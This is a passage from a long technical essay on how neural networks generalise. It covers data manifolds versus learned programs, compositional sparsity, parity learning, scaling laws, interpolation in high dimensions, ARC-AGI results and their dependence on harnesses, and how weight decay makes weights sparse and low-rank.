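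The line-length study is harder to explain that way. Two passages with 42 characters on the current line can be about anything, and they may be no more alike than either is to a passage with 90. The network has to work out the count before it can put them at the same point on the curve, and interpolating between similar training texts wouldn't give it the count.

Wurgaft and colleagues also studied a surface that formed while the weights stayed fixed. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and prompted Llama with a long list of the words that a random walk on the grid visited. The activations for the words came to form a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Moving along one axis of the sheet changed the predicted position in that direction and left the other coordinate almost unchanged. The words had no such arrangement in the training text, so the model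 must have built it from the prompt.

A representation manifold therefore doesn't prove that a network merely interpolates its inputs. The network may still interpolate at a later stage, as in the steering experiments, which worked because points between two activations produced intermediate outputs. Chollet's vector programs are also functions on an internal space of this kind.

The addition mechanism in Llama is closer to symbolic computation. It performs the same operation whether an 8 stands for August, an hour or a plain number, much as algebra applies the same rules whatever a variable stands for. But it still represents numbers as positions in a continuous space. *The Shape of Addition* attributes language models' arithmetic errors to noise in this geometry, which can produce the wrong digit when the model converts a position into a discrete answer.

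## Two explanations of how networks cope with high-dimensional data

Any account of what networks learn has to explain how they succeed on inputs with thousands of dimensions. The obstacle is called the curse of dimensionality. A brute-force way to approximate a function is to cut its input space into small boxes and store one value for each. If the output changes no faster than the inputs, an error of ε allows boxes about ε wide. One variable between 0 and 1 then takes 1/ε boxes, two take (1/ε)², and n take (1/ε)ⁿ. Smoother functions need fewer, and the general estimate is

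```
N(ε) ≈ ε^(−n/s)
```

where N is the number of parameters and s measures smoothness, for example by counting bounded derivatives. The MIT theorist Tomaso Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, takes a function of 1,000 variables with s = 1 and an error of 0.1. It needs about 10^1000 parameters, which no computer could store.

If the data lie on a manifold, the boxes only have to cover the manifold. With an intrinsic dimension of 10, the formula gives 10^10. If instead the function is composed of parts with two inputs each, each part needs about 0.1^(−2) = 100 parameters. Combining 1,000 inputs in pairs takes 999 parts, so the total is about 100,000 parameters.

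The manifold figure covers only part of the computation. Danhofer and colleagues split this solution into a function that finds an input's position on the surface and another that turns the position into an answer. By this count, only the second needs few parameters, and it is an open question whether networks can learn the first efficiently for complex data. The surface for real images also has more than ten dimensions. Pope and colleagues' lowest estimate for ImageNet, 26, would require 10^26 parameters at s = 1, but only about 3 million at s = 4. So the manifold explanation requires a smooth function as well as low-dimensional data.

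The figure for compositions is too low because errors build up. Pairing 1,000 inputs takes ten layers, and even if no layer amplifies earlier errors, ten errors of 0.1 could add up to 1. To keep the total error to 0.1, each part has to be accurate to 0.01, which takes 10,000 parameters per part, or 10 million in all. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives a general bound on this build-up. Under that bound, if each layer could double the errors, the network would need about 10^11 parameters, still far fewer than 10^1000.

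### What the theorems on compositional sparsity prove

Poggio's case rests on two theorems about compositionally sparse functions, which are built from parts that each take only a few inputs. The first compares deep and shallow networks. For parts with two inputs, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−d) parameters for d inputs, and no better general bound is possible. A deep network whose connections follow the composition needs only about dε^(−2), but designing one requires knowing the composition. Convolutional networks partly follow the composition of images, because each unit takes input from only a small patch.

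According to the second theorem, every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if a computer can evaluate it in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If the whole tape is written out once for each time step, one row below another, each cell's contents depend on only a few cells in the row above and on the machine's current state. The whole computation is therefore a grid of small parts, and a few neurons can compute each part.

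The theorem is too general to distinguish between the rival accounts. Copying the label of the nearest training example and interpolating along a known surface are both efficient computations, so both are compositionally sparse. Poggio accepts that any function an AI model computes must have a compositionally sparse form, even if that form isn't visible in the trained network. He also makes the stronger prediction that trained weights can be pruned heavily.

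The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the composition. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from its inputs and outputs alone. This is a worst-case result, and many particular kinds of circuit can be learned.

### Parity is easy to compute and hard to learn

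Parity is hard for networks to learn, although a short program can compute it. It also gives them no smooth surface to follow. The inputs occupy every corner of a many-dimensional cube, and flipping any relevant bit reverses the answer, so interpolating between neighbours is useless.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can compute parity exactly, with one more neuron than there are relevant bits. One layer is enough because parity depends only on how many of those bits are on. They prove that gradient descent with a little random noise, starting from ordinary random weights, fails to find such a solution, because the number of steps it needs to make any meaningful progress grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits.

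It fails because the gradient contains almost no information about how to improve the weights. The correction to a neuron's weights depends on how strongly its activity correlates with the right answer. For a neuron with random weights and a parity of 100 bits, their bound puts the typical correlation below one in 100,000. The noise is much larger than this signal, so the weights drift at random.

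The examples contain enough information for Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, to find the relevant bits from roughly as many examples as there are input bits. Researchers have made gradient descent learn parity by designing a network and starting weights that carry out Gaussian elimination, which is very different from ordinary training. Shoshani and Shamir's proof covers only simple networks, but it refutes the idea that gradient descent finds a short program whenever one exists.

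### Learning from intermediate steps

Poggio and his co-authors argue that training data can reveal the parts of a function. They say a network can learn any efficiently computable function if it has training examples for each part of one composition that produces it.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, tested this on the parity of 32 bits hidden among 64. They split the problem into a tree of 31 two-bit parities and applied a one-layer transformer repeatedly to its own output. The transformer learned nothing from final answers alone, but it solved the problem when they supplied the correct intermediate results during training. They proved that a single gradient step can then be enough.

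Scoring the intermediate results without feeding the correct ones back in was not enough, because early mistakes spoiled the later steps. The network succeeded once the researchers added a check that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones worked.

These experiments support Poggio's answer, but the network had a great deal of help. The intermediate results revealed which bits to combine, and the researchers built in the operation that combines them, so the network only had to learn the connections.

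Less help can still make learning much faster. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary networks need at least about d^(k−1) steps to learn a parity of k bits among d. When d = 50, that is 2,500 steps for k = 3 and 50 for k = 2. Revealing one intermediate result can reduce the problem from k = 3 to k = 2.

Danhofer and colleagues suggest that ordinary text supplies many such intermediate results, since people often write down their reasoning. This is plausible for language models, but it can't explain how a network learns from photographs that have only a label. Some functions provide their own intermediate signals. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, for example, a network can learn the first term, use it to learn the second, and then use that to learn the third. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no simpler terms for the network to learn first.

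### Where hierarchy and smoothness meet

Photographs may have a similar hierarchy of features. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) study this with artificial data from their sparse random hierarchy model. A class label produces a few high-level features, and each of these produces lower-level ones, much as a dog has a head and the head has ears and eyes. Every feature has several interchangeable versions, or synonyms. "Sparse" describes the inputs, which are mostly blank, not the weights. Each informative feature can move around within its own small patch of blanks.

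These movements are a discrete version of smoothly deforming a picture, such as slightly stretching a sketch of a dog. Ignoring them is like ignoring directions along a manifold that don't affect the answer, whereas ignoring synonyms requires the hierarchy. Tomasini and Wyart found that networks learn to ignore both the movements and the synonyms at the same training-set size, which is also the size at which their errors on new inputs fall. So the same training process can produce what each explanation predicts.

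For convolutional networks, the number of examples needed is roughly

```
P* ≈ C (s₀ + 1)² c m^L
```

where s₀ is the number of blanks per informative feature, c the number of classes, m the number of synonyms, L the number of levels, and C a constant. With s₀ = 2, ten classes, ten synonyms and three levels, this gives 90,000 examples times C. If each feature produces two others, every class has about 5 × 10^13 possible inputs. Adding levels multiplies the examples needed, but it multiplies the input dimension too, so the requirement grows only polynomially with dimension.

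The networks can learn this hierarchy because a feature's synonyms have the same correlation with the class label. With enough examples, that correlation stands out from chance and the network can group the synonyms. Without such correlations, of which parity is the extreme case, learning a hierarchy again takes exponentially many examples. A composition seems to be learnable when its parts are informative on their own, though these data are artificial and the main experiments used networks whose layers matched the hierarchy.

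### Two explanations of scaling laws

The manifold and program views also explain neural scaling laws differently. As a network or its training set grows, the loss above some minimum tends to fall as N^(−α), where N is the size and the exponent α is a constant. At α = 0.1, a tenfold increase in size removes about 21% of the loss above the minimum.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) predicted that α is about 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. Suppose a network fits the surface with N flat pieces, each about N^(−1/d) wide. The error of each piece grows with the square of its width, and a squared loss squares that error, so the loss scales as N^(−4/d). Experiments in which small networks learned to imitate random ones supported the formula. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) traced the exponents for both network size and amount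 of data to the same dimension.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposed that a network learns discrete skills instead of a surface, in order of how often the skills are useful. If the frequency of the k-th skill falls as k^(−(1+α)), the loss remaining after the network learns n skills falls as n^(−α). Networks trained on a toy dataset of many small parity problems behaved this way. They learned individual problems suddenly, but their average loss fell smoothly.

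Comparing exponents could in principle separate the two accounts. The simple manifold account gives network size and data the same exponent. In the skill account, a network also has to see each rare skill often enough, which lowers the data exponent to α/(1+α). At α = 1, the size and data exponents are 1 and ½, but at α = 0.1 they are 0.1 and 0.091, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the skill account to derive a joint law for model size and data, on the basis that rereading the same text adds no new rare skills.

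Estimating a dimension from an exponent is unreliable too. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses d = 2/α to get 26.3 from language-model results published in 2020, but about 5.7 from results published in 2022. It attributes the difference to undertraining in the earlier models. Sharma and Kaplan's formula would double both figures.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives both accounts from one model, in which random links join neighbouring inputs that the same function can handle. With few links, the inputs form separate clusters that act as skills. Above a critical density of links, one cluster dominates and the manifold account applies. At the critical density, the model predicts a data exponent of ½ for ReLU networks, much larger than the values near 0.1 common in practice. The paper shows how the two accounts could fit together,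 but does not show that real data have this structure.

Neither account fits modular addition well. According to *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026), intrinsic dimension is undefined there because the exact solution places a fixed set of points by symmetry rather than sampling a surface. Standard estimators still return a plausible dimension if the points are slightly disturbed. The fitted exponent also changes by about half between problem sizes, which the manifold derivation doesn't predict. The skill account fits poorly because no frequency is inherently more useful than another, and the frequencies identify the answer only in combination.

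*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent for language without using a manifold dimension or a list of skills. The prediction uses two measured exponents, β and γ. The correlation between two tokens at distance n falls as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token given a context of n tokens falls as n^(−γ). In a training set of P tokens, random variation is about P^(−½), so correlations are detectable only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Substituting that distance for n in n^(−γ) gives a data exponent of γ/(2β).

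| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short generated stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

The losses of small transformers followed these predictions closely. On TinyStories, doubling the distance over which a model can use context takes about 3.4 times as much text. Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from trained models, so the test isn't wholly independent of neural networks. Models of different designs did give similar values, however. The test also covers distances of only a few tens of tokens, and nobody has shown that the formula holds for the largest models.

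The formula assumes that a network quickly learns to use any context within its range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail at this because of the curse of dimensionality. Language statistics may set the exponent, but only for networks that can already exploit the structure of text, and the theory assumes that ability without explaining it.

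## Performance outside the training examples as a test of the accounts

Scaling laws describe how well a network does on new examples of the same kind as its training data, and every account predicts that it will do well on them. The accounts' predictions differ more for inputs unlike the training data.

On the manifold view, accuracy should fall as inputs get further from the training examples, and the mistakes should look like answers to nearby cases. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard. A network that has learned a program should succeed even far from its training examples, as long as the program's assumptions hold. If it has learned symbols, it should also handle a familiar item in a role that item never had in training. A program that runs on a curved representation should work for any value on the curve, but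 it might fail just past the ends, for example on a line of text longer than any the curve covers.

In practice these predictions overlap, because an approximate program can also get worse with distance from the training examples. For example, the small model that closes brackets in Python code gets worse on long lists. Testing the predictions also requires a measure of distance, and researchers don't even agree on when a new input lies between the training examples.

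### Why "interpolation" is hard to define

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a common definition of interpolation and extrapolation based on the convex hull. For points on a flat surface, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, it is the set of all weighted averages of the points. A model interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training set, and extrapolates otherwise.

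In high dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the convex hull of the training examples. Suppose each input is a list of independent random numbers. A new input can be inside the hull only if each of its coordinates lies between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate in the training examples. With 1,000 training examples, the probability of this is 999/1,001, or 99.8%, for one coordinate, but only about 21% for all 784 coordinates of an input the size of an MNIST picture. Nearly all the inputs that pass this check are still outside the hull, because the hull doesn't reach into the corners of the box formed by those ranges.

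Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, new points usually fall inside the hull of the training examples only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is about 10^13 for 100 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made the similar point that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outer 5% of the radius holds over 99% of the volume.

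The same happens with the activations of a trained network. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 activations in the last hidden layer of an image classifier. The hull of the training set contained 90% of ImageNet test pictures when they used 10 activations, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. They conclude that successful models extrapolate all the time, so whether an input is inside the hull is a poor predictor of how well a model will handle it.

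A defender of the manifold view will reply that the data have far fewer dimensions than the space around them. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether this helps, using an artificial one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions. They found that the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve mattered, and that the curve's low intrinsic dimension didn't help.

Their result is correct but does little to weaken Chollet's argument, as a circle shows. If there is a training example every 5 degrees around a circle of radius 1, a new point at 2.5 degrees is outside the convex hull, because the straight edge between its two neighbours runs 0.001 closer to the centre. Yet the training set covers that part of the circle well. The centre is inside the hull, although it isn't on the circle and is a full radius away from every example. Chollet means interpolation along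 the circle, and *Deep Learning with Python* explicitly separates this from averaging in the input space.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, checked whether test pictures fall inside the hull of the training set in a more suitable space. He trained small networks, each with 128 activations before the output, on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. He then used those activations to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and rebuilds it. Four to eight numbers in the narrow layer were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In the space of those numbers, nearly all the test pictures were inside the hull.

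Balestriero and colleagues had warned that reducing dimensions can create a false impression of interpolation. Every corner of a high-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but standard methods for plotting such data in two dimensions make many corners appear to lie inside it. Bonnasse-Gahot partly answers this concern, because he fed the rebuilt activations back into the classifier and it still worked. A bigger problem is that he used the last hidden layer, where activations collapse towards a few points even when the labels are random, so a low dimension there is weak evidence about the data.

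His more useful finding is that the distance to the nearest training example predicted the classifier's mistakes much better than whether a picture was inside the hull. He could compare the two because, with 16 numbers in the narrow layer, about half of the test pictures were inside the hull. Chollet's local generalisation implies this result, but it applies to small image classifiers and to test pictures from the same collections as the training pictures. Nobody has a comparable measure of distance for a language model trained on much of the internet.

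### Chollet's predictions from 2017

Chollet's forecasts are a different kind of test. In his 2017 essay for Keras, he wrote that no amount of data would let deep learning handle programming, scientific research, long-term planning or algorithmic work on data.

The prediction about programming has failed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, for example, describes demonstrations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built and deployed web applications from prompts. The prediction about reasoning looks wrong too. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. If so, the model can't simply have retrieved the proof, though it may have retrieved many of the techniques.

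The essay also said that learning to sort is tremendously difficult for a network. The current edition of *Deep Learning with Python* makes the narrower claim that a network that learns from examples of sorted lists needs a huge number of them to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs retraining to sort ten. A language model can avoid the difficulty by writing and running a short sorting program, so its success on such tasks doesn't refute the narrower claim.

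Chollet argues that larger models have made no progress on the problems he identified in 2017, including difficulty with novelty and sensitivity to wording. One of his examples is a riddle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1. He reports that language models usually answer correctly for numbers that are common online but soon make mistakes with others.

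A model that makes mistakes like this has memorised some answers, but it may also have learned something more general. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, on the blog Infinite Faculty, compares such mistakes to benign overfitting, in which a model memorises odd cases and is accurate elsewhere. A language model could give the stock answer to anything that resembles a famous riddle and still reason properly about less familiar problems. Similarly, in the network that adds modulo 113, memorised answers hid a general method for thousands of training passes.

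### What ARC tasks test

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to separate memory from adaptation. A task in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. Each pair follows the same hidden rule, such as "keep only the largest shape", and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so practice on earlier tasks should help little. The tasks require only basic ideas such as objects and counting, not specialist knowledge. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning.

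ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is

```
(human actions / AI actions)²,   with a maximum of 1
```

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes twice as many actions as that player scores 25% on the level. Scores are therefore not the share of games that a model solves. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%.

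On ARC-AGI-2, leading systems scored 3.0% in May 2025, though Chollet's book puts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in the low double digits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI itself reported a score of 95.0% in a table published in September 2026.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to high levels within six months. At the benchmark's release, ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet started with Mike Knoop to run it, reported a top score of 0.37%, which an April revision of its paper raised to 0.50%. The later results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* covers the July dispute over harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's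 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official harness, revised figure |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official harness |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official harness |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own run, with earlier reasoning kept |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize's Standard harness |
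| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness |

The Standard harness lets a model save notes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's reasoning from earlier moves and summarises it when it gets too long. Astra scored 54.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, both at the "high" reasoning setting. The weights were the same in both tests, so the score measures the whole system and not just what the weights contain. As of early October 2026, Astra's scores appear to be the latest records.

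Chollet accepts settings of this kind. Responding to OpenAI's results in July, he said that testers should not use a harness built for the benchmark, but may use general settings open to every user if they report them clearly. A purpose-built harness can be misleading. When researchers gave Opus 4.6 a harness they had built by hand, the model scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

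### How much of the gain is adaptation

High scores could also come from training on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and the company hasn't explained the model's gain. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning checked for this using Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, its output included the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

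This roughly matches Chollet's account, which predicts that success depends on how familiar a puzzle is. However, Ning's test is one small benchmark, and its results can't show what Anthropic trained on. ARC Prize attributes the same model's lead to stronger logical reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

ARC scores also don't show what method produced them. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. The program in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that reproduce the example grids, and it scored 13.33% on the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2. A small specialised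 network and an explicitly symbolic program therefore had similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, for what must be quite different reasons.

### Whether reasoning at test time changes the claim

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet credits the progress on ARC to test-time adaptation, which means searching or retraining while working on a problem. Between 2019 and 2025, language models without extended reasoning grew about 50,000-fold, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% to about 10%. In December 2024, o3 scored 76% at a cost of about $200 per task, and 88% at more than $20,000 per task. Chollet calls o3 the first model with signs of genuine fluid intelligence.

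A reasonable defence of Chollet's 2017 argument is that it described a model as one chain of continuous transformations, whereas a reasoning model runs through its layers thousands of times. Each pass ends with the choice of a token, which is a discrete step, and the next pass reads that token. Chollet says that putting a geometric transformation inside a loop removes some of its limits. This can matter a great deal. Kim and Suzuki's transformer learned a 32-bit parity only when it could work through intermediate results.

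Every language model that generates text takes its own output tokens as input, including the models Chollet considers mere databases, so this loop doesn't distinguish the new systems from the old ones. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* separates "base" models from reasoning systems by whether they have extended reasoning, which is a difference in training and in how long the model runs.

The weights of a reasoning model also usually stay fixed while it works on a puzzle. In a model that reasons in text, these fixed weights produce every step, including those that reject a failed idea and try another. Chollet wrote that the only thing one can do with a static database is retrieve information. If the weights can run a search that solves an unfamiliar game, either that statement is wrong or "retrieval" includes retrieving a general method for solving new problems, in which case the statement rules out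 little.

Chollet also predicted in the book that ARC-AGI-2 would need something beyond the test-time methods of 2025. Systems scored above 90% on it a little over a year later. Companies have published too little about their training to show whether the systems used a new kind of method or improved versions of the existing ones.

According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a compact notation for tracking the state and planning moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, sees this as vindication of his long campaign for symbolic models of the world, though he adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. But these symbols are in the text the model writes, which doesn't settle how its weights represent them, just as doing algebra on paper doesn't settle how a person's brain represents the symbols. The model must use the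 notation reliably enough to win, but its weights could do this with the approximate, curved representations that researchers have found in smaller models.

### Shallow solutions to arithmetic and orbits

Other studies suggest that a network can do well on its training task without learning the simple rule behind it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) traced how several open language models, including Llama 3, do short sums. They found that a small share of the neurons does most of the computation, and that each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One might activate when an input is within a certain range, and another when the answer is. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer usually ends up with the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both memorisation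 and a proper algorithm.

A bag of heuristics can be fairly systematic. If one neuron supports answers from 10 to 19 and another supports answers that end in 4, together they single out 14. With neurons for enough ranges and final digits, the same scheme would work for every sum. Feucht and colleagues later found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that add remainders, which could be the same kind of mechanism described in a more orderly way. The two descriptions imply different results for unusual numbers, because a loose collection of rules will have gaps that a complete system wouldn't. Chollet reports that language models without a calculator are only about 70% accurate on sums such as 4357 + 8936, and that accuracy depends on how common the digits are. This favours the loose collection, at least for the models he had in mind.

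Feucht and colleagues found that Llama answers month questions by first adding and then converting the sum into a month. This also counts against another of Chollet's claims, that language models are "entirely incapable" of composing functions. Chollet could reply that the model learned this particular combination in training.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on simulated orbits, and it became very accurate at predicting where planets would go next. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on planets. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that already used this law to predict orbits should have needed few examples to get the forces right. Instead, its predicted forces implied a different, wrong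 law, which changed depending on which examples the researchers used.

So the model hadn't learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse, but it could still have learned something compact. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force, and his rules are enough to predict where a planet will be. A network that had learned a version of them would predict orbits well and still fail a test about forces. Further analysis by Vafa and colleagues suggests that their model relied on narrower rules of thumb, but the failure with forces alone is consistent with either possibility. The main experiment also used a small specialised model whose training data didn't require it to represent forces, so it is weak evidence about what a large language model learns from physics textbooks as well as numbers.

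### Which accounts fit the record

Chollet was wrong in his strongest predictions from 2017, that deep learning would remain unable to program or reason however much data it was given. His narrower claim, that scale alone would bring little progress on unfamiliar puzzles, held up well until 2025, and the systems that have since done better use extra computation before they answer. The manifold account can explain the ARC results if a model stores search procedures as well as facts and styles, but it then predicts much the same behaviour as the program account.

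The program account explains success on new games more naturally, because a procedure for exploring and testing rules should carry over to games that look nothing like the training data. The orbit results are harder to explain this way. Newton's law is short, and the simulator used it to generate every training example, yet the network didn't learn it in a reusable form. Furman's hypothesis is compatible with this result if gradient descent finds whichever simple pieces reduce the loss soonest, and not necessarily the shortest program overall. Opus 5's trouble with unfamiliar combinations of rules is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the symbolic view, which predicts that known parts combine freely. None of these results tests the curved-representation account directly, because researchers haven't examined how Astra or Opus 5 represents the games internally.

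## Why training leaves weights approximately sparse and redundant

Researchers can't tell from benchmark scores what form a network's knowledge takes, so some look for clues in the weights. Several causes of small and repetitive weights have little to do with the data, so researchers need to know what produced such weights before treating them as evidence for any account of learning.

### Two penalties on size

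Many training methods add a penalty for large weights to the loss. The type of penalty determines whether any weights end at exactly zero. Suppose the loss for a single weight w is ½(w − 0.3)², so the best value without a penalty is 0.3, and the penalty has strength 0.5:

```
absolute:  ½(w − 0.3)² + 0.5 |w|        lowest at w = 0
squared:   ½(w − 0.3)² + 0.5 · ½w²      lowest at w = 0.2
```

As w moves up from zero, the loss initially falls at a rate of 0.3. The absolute penalty rises at a rate of 0.5, so any move away from zero increases the total. The squared penalty rises at a rate of 0.5w, which starts at zero, so the total keeps falling until w = 0.2.

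A squared penalty therefore shrinks weights without making them zero. Weight decay is equivalent to a squared penalty in plain gradient descent, but it can still produce zeros when weights multiply each other.

### How multiplication changes weight decay

Suppose a connection of strength w consists of two weights in a row, a and b, with ab = w. For w = 4, the squared penalty depends on how the two weights share the work:

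| a | b | ½(a² + b²) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 32.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

Since ½(a² + b²) = ab + ½(a − b)², the lowest possible penalty for a positive product w = ab is w, reached when a and b are equal. For a negative w, the lowest penalty is |w|, reached when a = −b. The loss depends only on the product, so training can make a and b equal in size without making the predictions worse. The squared penalty on a and b is then an absolute penalty on w.

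*Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) extends this derivation to longer products. With three factors, the lowest penalty is 1.5|w|^(2/3), so a connection eight times as strong has only four times the penalty. One strong connection therefore has a lower penalty than several weak ones with the same total strength.

The equivalence is exact in some simple networks, such as diagonal linear networks, which have no nonlinearities and give each input its own chain of weights. *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) notes that such a network with one hidden layer and weight decay has the same best solution as the lasso, which fits a linear model with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights.

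ReLU neurons allow a similar rescaling, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Once the incoming and outgoing weights are balanced, the penalty for a neuron is the product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) uses this to show that weight decay favours solutions with few active connections between neurons, and that stronger decay produces more zeros. The zeros come in groups because a vector has length zero only if all its entries are zero, so the neurons that remain active may have no zero weights.

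### Low rank in attention

The same argument works for matrices. Multiplying by a matrix is the same as applying a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The amounts of stretch are the matrix's singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Over all ways of writing W as ABᵀ, the smallest possible value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is the sum of W's singular values, where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. Weight decay on A and B therefore puts an absolute-value penalty on each singular value of W and can reduce the small ones to zero, lowering its rank.

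*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) works this out for a two-layer linear network. If the best fit to the data without decay has a singular value s, then decay of strength λ reduces it to s − λ in the product of the two layers, or to zero if λ is at least s. In a single matrix, the same decay reduces it to s/(1 + λ). With s = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, these formulas give 0 and 0.2, as before. If the singular values are 1, 0.6 and 0.2 and λ is 0.4, they become 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with two layers, so the rank falls from three to two. With a single matrix they become about 0.71, 0.43 and 0.14, so the rank stays at three.

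Attention contains products of this kind. The match between two positions depends on the product of the query and key matrices, and the information a head passes on depends on the product of the value and output matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that, for any differentiable loss, weight decay on the two factors gives the same local minima as a penalty on the singular values of their product. In an idealised version of gradient descent, the difference between the two penalties shrinks exponentially, so weight decay should start to act like the singular-value penalty early in training.

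"Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers" reports that stronger weight decay lowered the rank of both the query-key and the value-output matrix products in a transformer with 125 million weights. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, matching rows of the query and key matrices had nearly equal lengths, as the paper's derivation requires.

A larger experiment found a weaker effect at ordinary settings. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models with a billion weights using different amounts of weight decay. At the usual setting of 0.1, the query-key and value-projection products were both close to the highest rank the models' design allows. A setting of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed that of the value-projection product.

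As with the matrix of ones, low rank doesn't require any zero weights.

### What changes with modern optimisers

These derivations assume gradient descent on a loss that includes the penalty, but language models commonly use an optimiser called AdamW. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, and applies the decay separately. If training settles at a weight w with gradient g, then

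```
λw = −g / (|g| + ε)
```

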